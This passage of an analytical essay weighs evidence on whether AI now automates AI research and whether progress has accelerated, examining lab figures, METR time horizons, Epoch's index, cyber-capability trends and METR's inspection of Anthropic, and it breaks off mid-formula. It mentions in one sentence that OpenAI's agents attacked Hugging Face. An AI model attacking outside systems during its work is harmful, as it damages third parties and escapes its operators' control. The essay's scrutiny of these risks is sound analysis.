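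If one independent signature had a Bayes factor of 2, then 22 independent signatures would have a combined factor of about 4 million, enough to make almost any claim about the next decade nearly certain. If the 22 signatures are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, the combined factor is about 3.8, which raises a prior of 12% to 34%.

Nobody has measured how correlated the 22 authors' judgments are. Seven of them had already co-written a warning about extreme AI risks, published in *Science* in 2024. Four list an affiliation with a company that develops AI: Pachocki with OpenAI, Clark and the economist Anton Korinek with Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz with Microsoft. But the group also includes lawyers, economists and a philosopher, who presumably reason from different backgrounds. The formula also doesn't account for selection, since people sign papers they agree with and a list of authors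 doesn't show who declined.

### Tracing the evidence back

Chan and colleagues cite thirteen works in the main text of their section on how far AI has automated AI research. The counts by origin are as follows.

| What the works support | Written by Anthropic or OpenAI | Outside report quoting company statements | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does much of AI research | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| AI still does parts of it badly | 2 | 0 | 2 |

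More than half of the thirteen therefore contain information from the laboratories. The outside report is by METR, but the passages Chan and colleagues quote from it are statements by OpenAI and Google about how widely their staff use AI. Both percentages at the start of the section, on code and on research that AI carries out, come from Anthropic.

Some of the claims look weaker when traced to their source. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems "in some situations" predict better than human experts which next steps in research are worth taking. The evidence comes from a test by Anthropic, which selected 129 moments from real work sessions because the researcher was about to take an unproductive detour, and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time.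 In another 127 moments, when the human's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

Chan and colleagues also cite AI agents that did better than human experts on a safety research problem, which was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Anthropic's agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

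Their third example is a paper that was written by an automated system and passed peer review at a conference workshop. Jeff Clune, one of the 22 authors, helped develop that system with the company Sakana AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sakana's system had three manuscripts under review at the workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

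The evidence on whether automation could cause an explosion depends less on company figures, but it comes from a small group of researchers. The economist Parker Whitfill co-wrote the estimate of how quickly research reaches diminishing returns, a study of whether computing power would hold progress back, and the analysis behind the claim that productivity gains are approaching the threshold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI co-wrote the sources for both main inputs to the calculation in which progress speeds up tenfold. Chan and colleagues thank Ho and two of Whitfill's co-authors for comments on their paper, and they cite work by two of the paper's own co-authors, Korinek and Tom Davidson.

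This is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, and the circle does publish unwelcome results. Whitfill's study of computing power found that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as models grow. Still, if these researchers share a mistaken way of modelling research, their studies won't correct the mistake.

### What the laboratories count

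Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is conservative in some ways, since the company fails to detect some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. But it counts lines regardless of their value and leaves out the work of deciding what to build. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and concedes that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

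In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for more credible measurements and disputes how the company converts staff productivity into overall progress.

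In September, Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of the task itself, while a person gives only a general instruction and supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

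People described this result in stronger terms as they repeated it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) kept the company's word "leads" in quotation marks. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) used "drives" instead. Chan and colleagues call it work "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision", although a task can count as AL4 if AI completes most but not all of it. All these accounts rely on one blog post, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the company's claim.

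Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A constant bias would not explain the increase, though. If Claude's ratings doubled the true share in both months, the true share still rose from under 0.5% to 13%. The increase would be misleading only if the bias had changed, for example because staff began to describe their work differently. More seriously, the index measures who does the work but not how much the work matters or how much sooner the next model arrives because of it.

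OpenAI chose the target for its main claim, defined success and judged that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which Altman had set September 2026 as the deadline for a year earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines the intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. The job title does not show that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 workdays, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

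### Can outsiders check?

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the most extensive outside inspection so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how their staff use them. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic has also said it will admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These arrangements let outsiders test some of the companies' claims, but the companies still decide what to record, and outsiders cannot recover measurements the companies never made.

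In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, so the risk from automated research was very low. Most of the tests meant to measure the model's autonomy had become too easy for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. If their opinions have a correlation of 0.5, the formula above makes them equivalent to about 1.9 independent opinions.

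### Two questions and two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result. The test doesn't depend on a laboratory's records or on anonymous reviewers. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a weak test by comparison. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A company can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

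The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for data in tables becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credits for experiments, full internet access and six days, including a 24-hour extension that the researchers granted after the agent submitted a draft it had itself rated a "Weak Reject".

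The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had concluded that no usable signal existed after a few had failed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

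The logs show how the agents went wrong. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches, discarded them all within fourteen hours, and never changed its approach again. Their AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for AI use.

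The researchers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own software. This agent found more realistic data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again failed to make a new contribution. The first failures are therefore less likely to be due to one model or to poor tools.

Twelve collaborators predicted the results before the experiment. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Eleven of them answered a question about technical errors, and nine of those wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

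Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. If agents could answer half of such questions, they would fail twice 25% of the time. If they could answer a tenth, they would fail twice 81% of the time. The two failures therefore favour the lower rate by a Bayes factor of only about 3.2. The factor is smaller if the cases are correlated, which they probably are because both agents used the same model and software. The low scores add some information, because they show that neither paper was close to acceptance.

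The test's graders are co-authors of the study. They knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and the paper says their views could have affected the design and interpretation. Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the study, and OpenAI provided credits for the GPT-5.6 test. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done under that limit. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model on such work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The researchers also don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions. Laboratories may get most of their gains from tasks with a clear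 score, which agents already do well.

### What do experts outside the companies expect?

Surveys reduce the influence of any one company, but their headline dates depend heavily on the questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the experts' unconditional median would be later.

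The median forecast from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, is 2042. Its surveys have asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without a major disruption. This standard seems harder to meet than the institute's because it includes physical work, yet the date is eight years earlier. The gap must therefore come from something else, such as who answered or the institute's requirement that most of a panel agree. Wording alone can shift the median by far more than eight years. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, it was 2047 for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation.

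Neither date refutes a claim that AI research will be automated by 2028, since that could happen decades before AI surpasses top professionals in every field. The institute's experts also answered before the summer when Amodei says progress sped up. Survey respondents are not fully independent either, because many of them read the same benchmarks and company announcements.

### Who benefits from each answer?

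AI companies gain customers and investors if people believe that their models will soon do research on their own, so they are likely to praise the models whether or not that belief is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 95% chance of announcing a breakthrough in automated research if it has made one, and an 80% chance if it has made only routine progress. The announcement then has a Bayes factor of about 1.2. A statement against interest is stronger evidence, because people rarely make one without a reason to think it true. If the company has a 30% chance of publishing an embarrassing weakness when the weakness is real and a 2% chance when it is not, the admission has a Bayes factor of 15.

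A company's interest isn't always clear. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules. A slowdown could cost OpenAI a lot of money, which makes his warning more credible than an advertisement. But a warning also signals to investors that the product is powerful, and strict rules may be harder for smaller rivals to meet. Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Even so, sincerity shows only what people believe, and they may have based those beliefs on the same internal figures.

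Companies can also benefit from making automation look weak. In February, Anthropic argued that its model could not replace junior researchers, which supported its case that the model was safe to use. People who oppose a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, who argued that AI companies could pace themselves safely, runs Nvidia, which sells them chips. Academic sceptics have less money at stake, but those who have publicly predicted slow progress have reputations to protect.

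The best evidence may be what each side admits against its own position, since neither has much reason to invent it. Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team doubts that an explosion is near, found that agents could do all the engineering their two research projects required. Anthropic, which sells the agents, reports that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals and judging which problems matter. Both admissions describe a system that carries out research well once someone has decided what to do.

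## Has the pace of AI progress really changed?

Outsiders can check the proposition about pace more easily than those about feedback, transformation and leverage, because anyone can test a released model. Almost every chart of the results rises steeply at its right-hand edge, and many people take this as proof that a turning point has arrived.

### The bend at the edge of the chart

Steepness alone is no such proof. Suppose a quantity y grows at a constant rate g, so that y(t) = y(0) × e<sup>gt</sup>. Its values at two dates s years apart have the ratio

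y(t + s) / y(t) = e<sup>gs</sup>

The date t has dropped out, so the quantity grows by the same multiple over any five years. If it doubles every seven months, the latest twelve months always account for about 70% of its current height on a chart. The curve therefore seems to bend upward shortly before the chart ends, whatever the end date. A chart drawn at the end of 2020 shows a long flat stretch and then a sudden climb during that year. In a chart drawn at the end of 2026, the climb appears in 2026 and the growth of 2020 looks flat.

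An exponential curve that seems to bend upward on a linear axis is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because ln y(t) = ln y(0) + gt, where g is the growth rate. A turning point in pace requires a change in g, which would change the line's slope.

Even on a logarithmic axis, a total can curve upward when none of its parts is accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. If two companies grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, and the faster one starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, that combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third,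 although neither company has sped up.

Whether progress appears to accelerate gradually also depends partly on the scale used to measure ability, because a smooth upward curve on one scale can be a straight line on another. A sudden change in slope would still appear after any smooth rescaling, but with only one or two dozen noisy scores, it is hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

### One line or two

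To look for a change point, a date at which the rate of a trend shifts, a statistician fits the data twice:

one slope: y = a + bt

two slopes: y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the date of the break and c is the change in slope at that date. The formula with two slopes can never fit worse, because setting c to zero turns it into the other one. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common way of doing so, gives each fit a score, and the lower score wins:

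BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of quantities the statistician can adjust. The break adds two of them, c and τ. The two-slope fit scores better only if it cuts RSS by more than about 34% with 12 models, or about 14% with 50.

The penalty is not always large enough, because a statistician who tries many dates for τ and keeps the best one has many chances to find a break that isn't there. If she runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. She can avoid the problem by naming the date before she sees the scores, or by checking whether the fit predicts the scores of models released later.

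Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) applies the check to later models. Its researchers tried eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted scores for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in values between record-setting models so that companies that released models more often would not seem to progress faster.

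They applied this to four measures of capability, and on three of them progress had sped up relative to a single line from 2023. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and for other models. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and companies train it largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. The researchers already knew that reasoning models had arrived when they chose this split. But the split follows a known change in how companies build models, so a good fit is less likely to be luck than if they had searched freely over dates.

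Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular description of how it sped up.

### How METR measures a time horizon

One of those measures is METR's time horizon. Ordinary tests are poor at tracking long trends because models soon reach the top score, and the harder tests that replace them use different scales. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by rating every task by how long it takes a human expert. The original tasks ranged from 66 single steps of software work, which take between 1 and 30 seconds, to research problems that take experts eight hours.

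METR then gives a model all the tasks and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form, for a task of length L,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)<sup>β</sup>)

The horizon h is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the curve passes 50%, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.58, at which the model would still complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. At 80% success, Opus 4.5 was no better than older models, so an observer in late 2025 could have used the same test to report either a record or no progress, depending on the success rate they chose.

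### Three doubling times from one table

METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January and published doubling times for the horizon from three starting dates. A doubling time of d days corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2<sup>365/d</sup>.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
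| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the growth rate had been constant, the starting date would make little difference. Later starts give faster growth with both sets of tasks, as an acceleration would produce. However, all three trends end with the same recent models, so they aren't three separate findings. The trend from 2024 also uses the fewest models, and METR's table gives no margin of error for it. The 95% interval for the trend from 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

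The choice of tasks matters almost as much as the starting date. When METR switched to its new collection of tasks, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. This made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

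New models and corrections changed the figures again. In February 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Akimov reported in *AGI Progress Journal* that METR's trend from 2023 had a doubling time of 123 days. His own estimate for the latest six months was 45.5 days, or about 260-fold growth a year. In March METR corrected its method, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The data site Globaia, using data to April, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the trend from 2023. The three-year trend therefore hardly changed between January and April, but anyone announcing a turning point in February could have cited a six-month trend based on a handful of models.

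METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks in November 2025. From there, a year of growth at the rate of the trend from 2019 would take the record to about 19 hours, and a year at the rate of the trend from 2024 would take it to about 91 hours. Both are above the 16-hour limit, which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached by April, so METR's tasks cannot show which trend held in 2026.

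### The break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no such ceiling, since Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. The statistics resemble those of a school examination in which pupils answer different questions. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI models the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

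where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. The ECI likewise works out the difficulty of each benchmark from the models that took several of them. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores have any meaning.

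According to Epoch AI, the best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both measures cover many of the same models and draw heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

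The comparison also depends heavily on the period before the break. In Epoch's table of scores, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model of April 2024, a later version of GPT-4, scored 127.3, a gain of only 1.5 points in thirteen months. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had raised the record to 142.3. Some of the acceleration may therefore be recovery from an unusually slow year, though the margins of error on the early scores are wide enough that the true gain in that year could have been several points larger.

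In a later analysis with data to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. That rate is high, but it did not change over the two years. Up to September 2026, progress in released models had sped up only once, in 2024. El Louadi was therefore wrong to write in November 2025 that no inflection point had appeared, and this index would not have supported a claim in the summer of 2026 that progress had just sped up.

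### Why 2024?

Self-improvement is a poor explanation of the break. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code until February 2025, ten months after the ECI changed slope. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst puts the gap at 18 months or more, because he doubts that AI sped up any researcher before the coding models of autumn 2025. He relies on anecdotes for that later date, but even going by the code share alone, the supposed cause came after the break.

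Reasoning models fit the timing better, although OpenAI introduced the first of them in September 2024, five months after Epoch's date for the break. The discrepancy may come from the fitting method. The two fitted lines have to meet, so a sudden jump in scores moves their meeting point earlier. If the slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year and the scores also jump by J points, the lines meet J/7 years too early. A jump of about 3 points would move the meeting point from September to April. Between May and December 2024, the record rose by 10 points, about 5 more than it would have at the old pace.

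The pattern across subjects also favours this explanation. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe striking gains in those areas in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In roughly the first ten months of 2025, the best systems' scores rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from 10% to 25% on the mathematics test FrontierMath. Bengio and colleagues add that these gains came largely without bigger training runs.

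WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not trained their models much for such conditions. If AI had been speeding up AI research across the board in 2024, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. This evidence is weak because only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

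Higher total spending is a weaker rival explanation. Steady growth in computing power produces steady progress, so it cannot explain an acceleration unless that growth itself sped up, and Globaia shows the computing power behind the largest training runs growing about fivefold a year since 2020. But companies could also redirect money. Popst argues that they expanded new and expensive training methods from a very low starting point. Spending that starts at 1% of the total budget can grow tenfold in a year with little notice, and then tenfold again, but by then it takes up the whole budget and can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, the 2024 acceleration is real but temporary.

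Reasoning models and spending then become parts of one explanation, in which a new method arrived and spending on it rose rapidly. If that is right, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget. Two years of straight-line growth are some evidence against an early slowdown, but they don't rule out a later one.

### The exception in cyber attacks

Progress has departed from its trend most clearly in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview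 and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

The drop from 8 months to 4.7 is not itself a change point. The February figure describes the whole period since late 2024, most of which the November figure also covered. Either the trend had been faster than AISI thought, or a few strong new models made the fitted line steeper. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are better evidence of a break, because AISI had fixed its trend before it tested them. They also meet the test for a break that Epoch AI applied to its curves, in that the old line failed to predict new models.

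Two models are still very few. If both are above the old trend line by a similar amount, a single jump followed by growth at the old rate would explain them as well as a faster rate would. AISI says it is unclear whether a new trend has begun, and it describes the task suite as narrow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the February estimate requires 80% reliability and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Such a limit can understate what a model could do with more tokens.

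Governments had worried about hacking long before these results, and AISI did not choose the subject because progress in it had sped up. This matters because someone who looks through enough subjects will find one that has sped up by chance. The result is relevant to Amodei's fear of a botnet within 6 to 12 months. It is much weaker support for a claim about AI progress in general, because success at hacking is unusually easy for a computer to check, so companies can train for it as they do for mathematics.

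### A second acceleration inside Anthropic?

The evidence so far comes mostly from models that companies had released or were about to release. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on models that Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

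The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards, according to Globaia. The newer pace is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A constant pace would give a ratio of 1, which is roughly four standard errors away, so random scatter is an unlikely explanation. But the interval doesn't account for errors in the choice of benchmarks, and it would be too narrow if someone picked October 2025 after looking at the same scores.

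The answer depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks the report confirms what was already obvious, but he grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace.

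The acceleration ratio also falls, from 1.9 to 1.4, when METR adds models from other companies. METR says 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, because some of its later progress was then catching up. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, METR says 1.4 is too low.

Epoch's public scores give some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. In November 2025 Anthropic's best released model, Opus 4.5, scored 149.9, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0. A year later Anthropic held the record with Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia lists at 174. Anthropic had gained about 24 points and the frontier as a whole about 20. The frontier had previously gained 14 or 15 points a year, so its pace was about 1.4 times as fast, the same as METR's figure for all companies together.

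That agreement is weak evidence. It depends on comparing one model at each end of the year, and Epoch recalculates all its scores whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. The frontier was still following its straight-line trend in September, so almost all the extra speed comes from one release in November. Globaia itself leaves open whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

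METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. But Infobae also reports METR's doubts about the measurement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR does not take payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also disagreed with its host, judging that Anthropic's public risk report of August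 had understated the acceleration.

Public scores for models released by September 2026 support Chan and colleagues' description of progress as largely steady, but they could neither confirm nor refute Amodei's claim that progress sped up that summer. If the pace of released models had doubled on 1 July, from 15 points a year to 30, the best model would have been only about 3 points above the old trend by 12 September, when he published his essay. Epoch's margin of error for a single model can be larger than that; its interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157. Amodei presumably knew the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and these support his claim that progress sped up. But METR's comparison starts the faster period in October 2025, about eight months before the summer he named.

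## Does AI now speed up AI research enough to sustain the acceleration?

When METR inspected Anthropic, its researchers also estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused, so the inspection is evidence about feedback as well as pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that their tentative figure for October 2026 was about 80%, though they thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

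Even if AI speeds up AI research, the acceleration may not sustain itself. A better microscope lets a laboratory work faster, but it doesn't make the laboratory get faster every year. Without more staff or chips, AI research can keep speeding up only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the greater difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

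If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. METR's range for the overall multiple is 1.3 to 3, so if AI's share is still 80%, its factor would be between about 1.2 and 2.6.

METR presented the 80% figure as a guess. Its researchers had seen data on staffing and on spending on AI agents, and had interviewed about 15 people. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

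Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's strongest internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

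Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. Thomas Kwa of METR combined this figure with standard economic assumptions and concluded that coding agents alone had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI makes low-value code easy to produce. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

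One reason to take METR's overall result seriously is that it was unexpected. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's own criterion is whether AI has made its research twice as fast. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's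 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further in November and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The factor of about 1.8 calculated above is slightly below two, but the range around it extends well past two. Anthropic's August finding was therefore doubtful when the company published it, and METR's later evidence leaves the question open.

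According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to state exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with the company's own analysis and its position under the safety policy.

An advantage of this criterion is that a company can meet it long before AI does all the work. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. But doubling the pace of research is not a mathematical threshold for self-sustaining feedback. The feedback loop could become self-sustaining when AI has raised the pace by only a fifth, or fail to do so even when AI has raised it fivefold.

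### When a loop sustains itself

The standard test comes from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here E is effective research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

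growth rate = E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

If the workforce stays the same size, growth slows as A rises. When β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate.

Full automation changes this because better software then enlarges the workforce. If a company can run each AI researcher on half as much computing power, it can run twice as many on the same chips. E is therefore proportional to A. Substituting this into the formula gives

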